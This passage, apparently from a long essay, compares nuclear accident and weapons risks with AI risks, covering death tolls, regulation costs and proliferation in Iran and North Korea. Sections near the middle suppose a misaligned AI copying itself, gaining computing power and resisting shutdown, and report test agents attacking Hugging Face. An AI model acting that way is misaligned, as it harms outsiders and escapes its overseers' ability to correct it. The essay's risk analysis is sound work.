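| About 6 million, adding residents of other contaminated areas | 9,000 | Cardis and colleagues |
| 570 million people across Europe | 16,000 (range 6,700 to 38,000) | Cardis and colleagues |
| Everyone in the world | 27,000 (range 12,000 to 57,000) | Gronlund |

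The totals differ mainly because they count different groups of people, but also because they assume different risks per unit of radiation dose. The Ecologist's *It's not over yet! 40,000 more cancer deaths predicted in Chernobyl aftermath* describes an estimate that uses a smaller total dose than Gronlund's but assumes 0.1 deaths per person-sievert, nearly twice her figure. A 2009 book by Alexey Yablokov and two colleagues claims more than 200,000 deaths. Gronlund discounts it because she could not tell how they had compiled their material, some of which they admit does not follow Western scientific protocols.

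All these models assume that even a tiny dose carries a tiny risk. Our World in Data doubts this, partly because one study found that cancer rates in Ukraine were no higher near the plant than farther away. It estimates 300 to 500 deaths in total. But the study is weak evidence against the models. Cardis and colleagues predict that radiation will cause only 0.9 per cent of cancer deaths among the 6 million people in contaminated areas and 0.01 per cent across Europe. Cancer statistics could easily miss increases that small, so the statistics are compatible with either 400 deaths or 27,000.

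At Fukushima, the evacuation killed far more people than the radiation did. The Japanese government has attributed one worker's fatal lung cancer to radiation. The UN Information Service (2021) reported that UNSCEAR had found no documented harm to residents' health directly due to radiation. But infoLibre's *Quince años después de Fukushima* (2026) reports 2,348 "disaster-related" deaths in Fukushima prefecture by the end of 2025, more than the 1,831 people the tsunami killed there directly. The category covers people whose injuries or existing illnesses got worse under the strain of evacuation, according to Jiji Press' *15 Years On* (2026). Forty patients died during the evacuation of one hospital.

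The tsunami also drove people from their homes, so the reactors were not responsible for all of Fukushima's disaster-related deaths. But neighbouring Miyagi had only 932 disaster-related deaths, even though the tsunami itself killed more than 9,000 people there, so the nuclear evacuation probably caused most of Fukushima's. Nobody knows how many people radiation would have killed if everyone had stayed.

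Death tolls also leave out the loss of homes and communities. The Japan News' *Fukushima Towns Only Back to 20% of Population Before Nuclear Disaster* (2026) reported that the evacuated areas of 11 municipalities had 17,818 residents, down from 88,330 before the accident. The town of Futaba had 193 residents.

Even with these accidents, nuclear power has killed few people relative to the electricity it produces. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* (2020) estimates about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, 18 for oil, 3 for gas, 1.3 for hydropower, 0.04 for wind, 0.03 for nuclear and 0.02 for solar. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. The nuclear figure assumes 433 deaths from Chernobyl. Gronlund's estimate of 27,000 would raise it to about 0.3, still far below coal and gas. The fossil fuel figures may be too low, because they come from European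 plants with good pollution controls.

### How often reactors have melted

Containment buildings and evacuations can save lives after a core has melted, so few deaths do not necessarily mean few accidents. Five power reactors have had major core melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The world's power reactors have run for a total of about 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). If they had all just met the NRC's benchmark of one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years, we would expect two melts.

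| How Fukushima counts | Total | Observed rate | Chance of at least this many if the true rate were 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As one event | 3 | 1 in about 6,700 reactor-years | About 32 per cent |
| As three melted cores | 5 | 1 in 4,000 reactor-years | About 5 per cent |

The record is a little worse than the benchmark when counted by events, but this could easily be bad luck. It looks more like evidence that reactors have missed the benchmark when each melted core is counted separately. However, the 5 per cent figure assumes that the melts were independent, and one tsunami caused three of them. The count of three events is therefore better for predicting how often the world will face a nuclear emergency. But the benchmark applies to each reactor, and an analyst who studied the Fukushima units one at a time would have missed the risk of one flood damaging several of them.

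The accident rate also depends on which accidents are counted. Leaving out Chernobyl, whose design had no containment building, would lower the rate, while adding smaller melts, such as those at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, would raise it. At the observed rates, about 400 running reactors would have one accident every 17 years, or one melted core every 10 years. There has been no major melt since 2011, which is encouraging, but 15 years is too short to show that the rate has fallen.

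### Deaths from nuclear weapons

The two bombs dropped on Japan in 1945 killed more people than all reactor accidents combined, by any credible estimate. The Radiation Effects Research Foundation (RERF), a Japanese-American body that studies the survivors, estimates in its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Atomic-bomb Survivor Research Program* that 90,000 to 166,000 people died in Hiroshima and 60,000 to 80,000 in Nagasaki within two to four months. The ranges are wide because the bombs destroyed military records and killed whole families, leaving nobody to report the deaths, and because nobody knows how many forced labourers were in the cities. RERF's *A Brief Description* (2014) gives totals by the end of 1945 of more than 110,000 in Hiroshima and more than 70,000 in Nagasaki.

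Radiation caused about 1,900 cancers up to 2000 among survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombings, far fewer than the early deaths. About half of each bomb's energy went into blast, a third into heat and 15 per cent into radiation. Chernobyl contaminated the ground much more heavily than the bombs did, because its reactor held about 3,600 kilograms of uranium-235, compared with 64 in the Hiroshima bomb. The Hiroshima bomb was deadlier than Chernobyl because it released its energy in an instant above a crowded city.

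Weapons programmes have also had accidents. Our World in Data cites an estimate of about 200 deaths from a 1957 disaster at Kyshtym, a Soviet site that made plutonium for bombs.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 12,200 nuclear warheads at the start of 2025, including some 2,100 on high alert. Many are at least five times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Keeping weapons ready to fire within minutes leaves little time to check a warning of attack, and several such warnings have been false.

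In November 1979, the American warning system showed a large Soviet missile attack because somebody had fed a training scenario into it. Officers checked the satellites and radars and found no sign of an attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced another false warning, and bomber crews started their engines. In 1983, sunlight on high clouds caused a Soviet satellite system to report five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket, and President Yeltsin's aides activated his nuclear briefcase. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the operators.

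These incidents show that warning systems fail, but not how close the world came to war. People found the mistake each time, so the incidents could be evidence either of danger or of checks that work.

### Why a small chance of war dominates

In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), the engineer Martin Hellman used this history to estimate how often serious crises arise and how likely they are to escalate. He put the yearly chance that a crisis like that of 1962 would lead to full-scale war at between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave 1 per cent. Over about 20 years, these estimates average roughly 0.25 and 0.05 per cent a year.

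Multiplying the chance of an event by its death toll gives the expected deaths, the average toll if the same year could be repeated many times. A 0.05 per cent yearly chance of 10 million deaths gives 5,000 expected deaths a year, and a 0.25 per cent chance gives 25,000. For reactors, Gronlund's estimate of 27,000 deaths from Chernobyl, plus about 2,300 from Fukushima, averages roughly 400 a year over some 70 years of nuclear power. Weapons would be the smaller danger only if the chance of a nuclear war that killed 10 million people were below about 1 in 25,000 a year, which is less than a tenth of even the superforecasters' estimate.

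The size of the gap is mostly guesswork. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a war with these weapons, so forecasters can't check their probabilities against a record as reactor analysts can. Estimates of the death toll vary even more. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Nature Food* that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. That is 500 times the forecasters' threshold. Other modellers think much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere, which would make the famine far smaller.

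But nuclear weapons rank as more harmful than reactor accidents regardless of the forecasts. The lowest combined estimate for Hiroshima and Nagasaki is 150,000 deaths, more than twice the sum of Gronlund's highest estimate for Chernobyl and all disaster-related deaths in Fukushima. Supporters of nuclear deterrence would reply that the bomb has also prevented wars between great powers. Nobody can count the wars that did not happen, but even if weapons have saved lives this way, they would still pose a greater danger than reactors.

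### Why regulators concentrated on accidents

People worry more about reactors than dams, even though dam failures have killed more people. The failure of China's Banqiao dam in 1975 killed about 171,000 people, according to Our World in Data. Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) helps explain this difference. In one of the surveys he describes, American students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. Slovic found that people judge a risk partly by how much they dread it and how unfamiliar it seems. Radiation from a reactor may provoke both reactions because it is invisible, can cause cancer decades later and comes from a plant that somebody else decided to build.

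In *Nuclear Fear* (1988), the historian Spencer Weart argues that people's images of nuclear war shaped how they saw reactors. If he is right, some of the opposition to nuclear power came from fear of weapons. People may have directed that fear at reactors because they could hope to stop them. Residents could object to a reactor at a public hearing, a chance they didn't have with missiles.

Public protests against fallout helped bring about the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and perhaps a million people marched for disarmament in New York in 1982. The difference between reactors and weapons is clearer in law than in public reaction, because the NRC can refuse to license a power station, while no independent regulator has that power over warheads.

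### Whether regulation made nuclear power too expensive

Some people think this attention to accidents did more harm than the accidents. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, argues in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that excessive caution held back civilian nuclear power and that the same attitude to AI will cause deaths. The argument has some force. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and generating that much from coal would kill about 200 people, based on Our World in Data's figures. If safety rules caused a coal plant to be used instead of a reactor, they could easily lead to more deaths than they prevented.

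It is harder to establish whether regulation priced reactors out of the market. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen argued that constantly tightening rules had quadrupled the cost of an American plant, after inflation. New requirements often arrived during construction, so builders had to redesign or replace finished work while paying interest on their loans. The accident at Three Mile Island led to more such changes.

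But American utilities had already cancelled dozens of reactors before that accident, because electricity demand grew more slowly than expected and borrowing became more expensive. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in the journal *Joule*, examined American reactor construction costs between 1976 and 1987 and traced 72 per cent of the increase to indirect costs, such as engineering services and on-site supervision. Regulation caused some of that work. They also found that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, partly because of safety rules and partly because workers became much less productive.

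Other countries have had mixed results building reactors. Jessica Lovering and colleagues (2016) found that construction costs fell over time in South Korea, which built standard designs repeatedly. Critics objected that nobody had independently audited the Korean figures. In the US state of Georgia, the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant cost more than twice the original estimate and began operating about seven years late, partly because construction began before the detailed design was complete.

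Regulation probably raised the cost of nuclear plants substantially, but so did poor project management and rarely building the same design twice. For AI, the more useful warning is about rules that change halfway through a project, since a developer can plan for a strict standard more easily than for one that keeps changing. The comparison with coal is harder to apply to AI because nobody knows how many people would die if a model arrived a year late, whereas the number who die when coal replaces nuclear power is roughly known.

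### When an accident has no upper limit

Nuclear weapons rank well ahead of reactor accidents in harm, but this doesn't show that misuse of AI must be worse than AI accidents, because the nuclear ranking depends partly on a physical limit. A reactor contains a fixed amount of radioactive material, and an accident can't create more reactors. Even a release much larger than Chernobyl's would leave most of the world habitable. A misaligned AI system, however, might copy itself, acquire more computing power and resist attempts to shut it down. If it could do all this well enough, people might be unable to correct its first failure.

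The nuclear age had one accident scenario of this kind. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a fission bomb could heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing energy that would heat the surrounding air and could spread the reaction around the planet. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this would not happen. In *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the energy that fusion would add at each temperature with the energy that the hot gas would lose as radiation. The losses were always larger, so the reaction would die out. They still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and lacked satisfactory experimental support.

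Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said later that he would have accepted at most about a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. With 2.3 billion people alive at the time, even that limit implied about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. Bethe maintained that ignition was impossible.

*Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, argues that a very low calculated risk is only as reliable as the calculation. Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, but one in a thousand such calculations has a serious flaw. The possibility of a flaw then matters much more than the calculated chance. American weapons designers made a flawed calculation before the Castle Bravo test of 1954. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one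 form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

Teller's group could compare energy gained with energy lost because they knew which process would have to spread. AI developers have no comparable equation for whether a misaligned system could gain influence faster than people could take it away. So nobody can rule out the worst AI accident on physical grounds, as Meneley could for a reactor exploding like a bomb, although this doesn't show that the risk is high.

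### How experts rank AI accidents and misuse

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 60 people who work on nuclear weapons, AI and national security. Participants regarded the catastrophic effects of using nuclear weapons as certain and fairly well understood, but saw the risks from AI as uncertain, changing and spread more widely across civilian and military life. CISAC suggests that AI's effects may be more like nuclear winter than nuclear war, with damage spreading slowly from one system to another. It gives the example of disinformation and synthetic media eroding trust and democratic participation.

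The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society without ranking them. Its evidence is more concrete for misuse than for malfunctions. Criminals already use AI for fraud and cyberattacks, and several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. Unreliable systems also already cause harm, but the report found that experts disagreed widely about loss of control. It judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, though they were improving. The report came out in February, five months before OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face. That attack showed that a malfunction can hurt outsiders even before a model's release, although people were still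 able to stop it.

Many AI researchers are also concerned about misuse. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and 86 per cent thought that the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure was 73 per cent both for AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people.

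Accidents get more weight in the survey's estimates of extinction risk than in its ratings of concern, which don't measure how many deaths a problem could cause. The median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, at 5 per cent. When the question specified that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, the median was 10 per cent. A single cause can't be more likely than all causes together, and the two versions went to different groups of respondents, so the wording probably affected the answers. The numbers are too unstable to rank the two dangers by expected deaths, but they suggest that many researchers take seriously the possibility of an accident with no limit on its harm, even though the harm they can already see comes largely from misuse.

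## Whether civilian nuclear programmes lead to weapons: Iran, North Korea and the wider record

Nuclear weapons have killed far more people than reactor accidents, so the worst consequence of a civilian nuclear programme could be a bomb. Reactors running on imported fuel give a country no direct route to a bomb, but a country that enriches its own fuel does most of the enrichment needed for bomb material, even if it only wants electricity.

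### How close reactor fuel is to bomb material

Most enrichment plants use centrifuges, which spin uranium in the form of a gas. The heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards, leaving a slightly higher share of uranium-235 near the middle. One machine enriches the uranium only slightly, so operators connect hundreds or thousands of them. Natural uranium goes in, and enriched product and depleted waste come out.

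Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). Barzashka and Oelrich, in *Separation Theory*, trace the idea to the physicist Paul Dirac, who in 1941 assigned uranium a "value" that depends on how enriched it is. If x is the share of uranium-235 and ln is the natural logarithm, the value of one kilogram is:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

The separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

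SWU = P × V(product) + W × V(waste) − F × V(feed)

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed. Suppose a plant makes one kilogram of 90 per cent uranium-235 from natural uranium, which contains 0.711 per cent, and leaves waste containing 0.3 per cent. All the uranium-235 in the feed ends up in the product or the waste, so the plant needs (90 − 0.3) ÷ (0.711 − 0.3) = 218 kilograms of feed and produces 217 kilograms of waste. The separative work is 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6 = 193 SWU.

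The same formula gives the work behind uranium at lower levels, with the same 0.3 per cent in the waste throughout.

| Enrichment | Where it occurs | Amount needed to make 1 kg at 90 per cent | Work already done | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67 per cent | The limit in Iran's 2015 deal | 26.6 kg | 124 SWU | 64 per cent |
| 5 per cent | Power reactor fuel | 19.1 kg | 137 SWU | 71 per cent |
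| 20 per cent | Some research reactor fuel | 4.6 kg | 174 SWU | 90 per cent |
| 60 per cent | Iran's most enriched stock | 1.5 kg | 188 SWU | 98 per cent |
| 90 per cent | Weapons | 1 kg | 193 SWU | 100 per cent |

The early steps of enrichment take most of the work because they remove most of the unwanted uranium-238. By the time the uranium is enriched to 5 per cent, 218 kilograms has shrunk to 19, so the centrifuges have much less gas left to process.

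Reactors also need far more uranium than bombs do. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant*, Barzashka and Oelrich compare an enrichment plant to a pump. The plant can enrich a lot of uranium slightly or a little uranium highly, just as a pump can push a lot of water a short way uphill or a little water much further. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb, and producing it from natural uranium takes about 5,360 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. Barzashka and Oelrich calculate that a plant sized to fuel one large reactor could instead make enough for 20 bombs a year from natural uranium, or 52 from reactor fuel.

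### Iran's path to the threshold

Iran's nuclear programme began with American help. The two governments signed a cooperation agreement in 1957, and ten years later a research reactor started up in Tehran. The United States supplied both the reactor and its fuel, which was enriched to about 93 per cent. Iran joined the NPT in 1970. The Shah planned a large fleet of nuclear power stations, and a West German company began building the first at Bushehr in 1975. The 1979 revolution stopped the work. Russia finished the plant, which began supplying electricity in 2011.

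The Bushehr power reactor contributes little to Iran's ability to build a bomb, because Russia supplies the fuel and takes it back after use. The danger comes from a separate enrichment programme, which Iran started secretly in the 1980s with designs and parts from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a large enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran said the plant would make reactor fuel.

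The IAEA and Western governments say that Iran also had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. In its final assessment in 2015, the IAEA found that this work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific research and acquiring some relevant skills. Iran has always denied seeking a bomb.

The size of Iran's enrichment programme doesn't settle what it was for. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), the physicist John Holdren estimates that before the strikes of 2025 Iran had the capacity for 60,000 to 100,000 separative work units (SWU) a year. Bushehr, its only power reactor, would need about 150,000, so Iran's centrifuges could not have fuelled it. Yet 60,000 SWU would be enough for 11 bombs a year by the IAEA's measure. Holdren thinks Iran probably had several motives. It may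 have wanted the option of a weapon, protection in case Russia cut off Bushehr's fuel, and a start towards fuelling future reactors.

In 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, which ordered it to stop some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused. Iran kept enriching uranium, and in 2010 it raised the level to 20 per cent, saying that it needed fuel for the Tehran research reactor. This was plausible, since the reactor was running out of fuel and talks about a foreign supply had failed. But the higher level also meant that Iran had done 90 per cent of the work needed to make weapons-grade uranium, up from 71 per cent.

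By then Natanz had been sabotaged with Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel. The worm changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, while showing the operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that Iran lost about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran soon replaced them. Ivanka Barzashka, who co-wrote *Separation Theory*, argued in 2013 that the evidence for serious damage was inconclusive and that the attack might even have helped Iran in the long run.

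### What the 2015 deal limited

The 2015 deal between Iran and six world powers capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent and Iran's stock of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms. According to The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, Iran could keep running 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges, each doing about 1 SWU of work a year. At that rate, Iran would need just over a year to make enough material for one bomb from natural uranium, or somewhat less if it started with its permitted stock.

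The deal left Iran with the knowledge and some of the equipment to make bomb material, but negotiators designed it to give other countries about a year to react if Iran tried. Its main limits would have expired after 10 to 15 years. Critics thought the deal legitimised a programme that Iran should have had to give up, while supporters doubted that Iran would have accepted anything stricter.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear deal in May 2018, although IAEA inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran began breaking them the following year. In April 2021 an explosion damaged the enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel and announced two days later that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, a level that power reactors do not use.

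By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Holdren calculates that enriching the whole stock to weapons grade would take about 1,500 separative work units (SWU), which Iran's centrifuges could have done in five to nine days. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* estimates that Iran might have been able to make enough weapons-grade uranium for five weapons in about a week. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has said the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs. The 60 percent uranium could also be used in a weapon without further enrichment, though the weapon would be heavier or less powerful.

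Iran would still have had to build the weapon itself. Holdren cites estimates of a month to a year for this step. Iran Watch points out that, while enriching the uranium, Iran could make the other parts in laboratories small enough to be hard to detect.

### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. A later IAEA report, published by the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026), describes what followed. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, and inspectors visited some undamaged sites. But European governments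 brought back UN sanctions that month, and in November Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

A new war began on 28 February 2026. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), the first American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The heaviest fighting ended in April, but JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) describes an American strike on an Iranian missile site and Iranian drone attacks on Bahrain in mid-November.

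The bombing badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, and Grossi said in October 2026 that he had seen no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild them. But the attacks also left outsiders knowing much less about the uranium Iran had already enriched. Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian sites almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In November 2026 the agency could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. In its report, the agency did not accuse Iran of diverting any of it, but said it could not rule this out.

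The agency is also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared shortly before the 2025 war. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that inspectors had planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. They have never seen the plant, and the agency doesn't know exactly where it is.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council again. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) expects little to result, because Russia and China opposed the decision and can veto any action by the Council. Iran let inspectors into Bushehr later that month, but says they cannot return to the bombed sites while the American president keeps threatening to attack. The United States, Britain, France and Germany call Iran's refusal "stonewalling"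 (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

Iran has an obvious interest in hiding its remaining stockpile, but its complaint has some substance. The Business Times notes that military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. A government that expects inspectors' reports to lead to air strikes has a reason to keep inspectors out, whether or not it is building a bomb.

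The strikes may also have made Iran more likely to want a nuclear weapon. Holdren thinks its incentives are surely greater than before February 2026, though he says outsiders cannot tell how long it would need to build one. He estimates that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade material for three bombs in four and a half months if it could recover a quarter of its highly enriched uranium and had about 200 of its more powerful centrifuges. In late November, the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that Iran's parliament was ready to pass a law leaving the NPT as soon as the country's leaders decided to.

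### North Korea's path to the bomb

North Korea has already left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its nuclear programme began with Soviet help. Soviet institutes trained its scientists from the 1950s, and the Soviet Union supplied a small research reactor that started up at Yongbyon in 1965. North Korea then built a larger reactor there on its own, based on a publicly available British design. This reactor started in 1986 and could generate only about five megawatts of electricity, but it was well suited to making plutonium for weapons. It also ran on natural uranium, so North Korea didn't need an enrichment plant to fuel it.

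North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, when the Soviet Union made membership a condition for supplying power reactors, which North Korea never received. It put off inspections until 1992, when the IAEA's samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. The following year it announced that it would leave the treaty, but suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

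In 1994 North Korea removed about 8,000 fuel rods from the Yongbyon reactor. The rods contained enough plutonium for several bombs. The United States considered bombing the site but negotiated instead. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea shut down the reactor and its reprocessing plant, and inspectors stayed to watch them. In return, an American-led group promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two light-water power reactors. The deal used civilian nuclear power as a reward for giving up a route to weapons. This made some technical sense because light-water reactors need enriched fuel from abroad and produce plutonium that is less suitable for bombs.

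During the eight-year freeze, North Korea secretly obtained centrifuge technology from Khan's network, which had also supplied Iran. In October 2002 American officials said North Korea had admitted to an enrichment programme, which it then denied. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT, claiming that it needed to give only one day's notice because it had served the rest of the notice period in 1993. It extracted the plutonium from the stored fuel rods, tested a bomb in October 2006 and tested five more by September 2017.

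Supporters of the 1994 deal rightly emphasise that it stopped North Korea from making plutonium at Yongbyon, where inspectors were watching, until the deal collapsed. Critics are also right to emphasise that North Korea cheated by starting work on another route to a weapon.

Inspectors returned in 2007, but North Korea expelled them again in 2009. The following year it showed visiting American scientists a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. In April 2026 Grossi put North Korea's arsenal at a few dozen warheads, according to The Straits Times' *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity*. The Greek outlet LiFO (2026) cites estimates of about 50 and a warning from South Korea's president that the North may be making enough material for 10 to 20 more each year.

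The IAEA now depends largely on satellite images to monitor North Korea. In September it reported an additional enrichment plant at Yongbyon, according to CNA's *IAEA members raise 'concern' over North Korea nuclear expansion* (2026). In November Grossi said North Korea had also extended its original enrichment plant there, according to AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026).

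### Why Iran stopped short and North Korea did not

Iran and North Korea followed similar paths for a long time. Both accepted foreign help with research reactors, joined the NPT, bought centrifuge technology from Khan and hid work from inspectors. North Korea then left the treaty and built weapons, while Iran stayed in it and, as far as anyone has shown, has never built any.

Iran had more to lose than North Korea because it depended on selling oil abroad, while North Korea traded with few countries and could count on China not wanting it to collapse. North Korea was also harder to attack, because its artillery could hit Seoul. Iran's leaders may have thought being close to a bomb would give them much of its deterrent value without the consequences of leaving the treaty. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risks, argues in the magazine Asterisk that Iran might already have succeeded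 if it had been more patient and had not started weapons work too early.

Iran's closeness to a bomb did not deter Israel or the United States from attacking it. Other governments could conclude that stopping at the threshold is the worst choice, since it attracts attacks without providing the weapons to prevent them. North Korea's experience supports this less clearly than it seems to, because the United States decided against bombing Yongbyon in 1994, before North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon. The danger to Seoul was already a strong reason not to attack.

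No commercial power station in Iran or North Korea supplied the material for a bomb. Civilian cooperation gave both countries trained scientists and experience with reactors, and Iran's civilian plans also gave it a reason to enrich uranium. The most dangerous steps were Iran's purchase of centrifuge technology and North Korea's construction of a reactor suited to producing plutonium.

### India's research reactor and Iraq's

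India is a more direct example of how peaceful aid can lead to a bomb. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water it needed. India promised to use them for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier required international inspections. India separated plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel and in May 1974 set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. Exporting countries responded by listing items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards and by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

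Iraq shows what can happen when another country pre-emptively destroys a civilian reactor. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was almost ready to start. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had been exploring a bomb without a firm plan. After the attack, Saddam Hussein backed a secret enrichment programme. IAEA inspectors kept visiting Iraq's declared sites throughout the 1980s but missed the programme, which UN teams found and dismantled after the 1991 Gulf War.

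Defenders of the raid reply that Osirak could have given Iraq plutonium before that war. Braut-Hegghammer thinks this was unlikely, because the reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium and inspectors and French technicians would probably have noticed an attempt. Nobody can know how quickly Iraq would have moved towards a weapon if Israel had left the reactor alone.

Israel's 2007 attack on a secret Syrian reactor had a better result, since Syria never rebuilt it. But Syria had relied on North Korean help and fell into civil war four years later. Iraq and Iran had larger groups of scientists who could start again elsewhere.

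These cases support Hendrycks and Khoja's modest claim that sabotaging a dangerous AI project could buy time. They also suggest that the target may restart in secret, as Iraq did, or escalate, as Iran did after the Natanz explosion. The attacks on Iran ended the kind of inspections that Hendrycks and Khoja's proposal would need to make deterrence stable.

### What studies of many countries found

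Famous cases can make civilian programmes look more dangerous than they are, because countries that accept help with civilian nuclear power and never seek a bomb get little attention. Political scientists have tried to correct for this by comparing many countries over decades.

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann collected more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. After allowing for other influences such as industrial capacity, military disputes and alliances, he found that countries with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme or acquire a bomb, especially if they also faced military threats. Even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists, increased the risk. Fuhrmann argues that civilian help makes a bomb cheaper and gives leaders more confidence that they could build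 one. His book *Atomic Assistance* (2012) develops this argument and also finds that suppliers often provide help to strengthen allies or win influence.

About 80 per cent of the countries that began weapons programmes had already received civilian nuclear help. The exceptions were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which started before such help was available. The figure is weaker evidence that civilian help leads to weapons than it seems, because after the mid-1950s almost any country with a serious interest in nuclear technology could get some help, including dozens that never tried to build a weapon.

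Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor replied to the article in the same journal, *International Security*, in 2010, and Fuhrmann responded. Kroenig's own research points to a narrower danger. *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received what he calls sensitive assistance, meaning weapon designs, large amounts of bomb material, or help building enrichment or reprocessing plants. France, for example, helped Israel build a reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona.

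In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) found that countries receiving IAEA technical help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons. This is awkward for the IAEA, which both promotes and inspects nuclear technology, but it also suggests that the type of help matters.

Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries running or building power reactors had not been significantly more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons. Miller accepts that power programmes give countries skills useful for making weapons, but argues that two political effects counteract this. A power programme attracts foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons programme easier to discover. It also makes a country more vulnerable to sanctions, because its reactors may depend on foreign fuel, parts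 and loans. In the mid-1970s, South Korea dropped its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant after the United States threatened to withhold support for a South Korean power reactor if the purchase went ahead.

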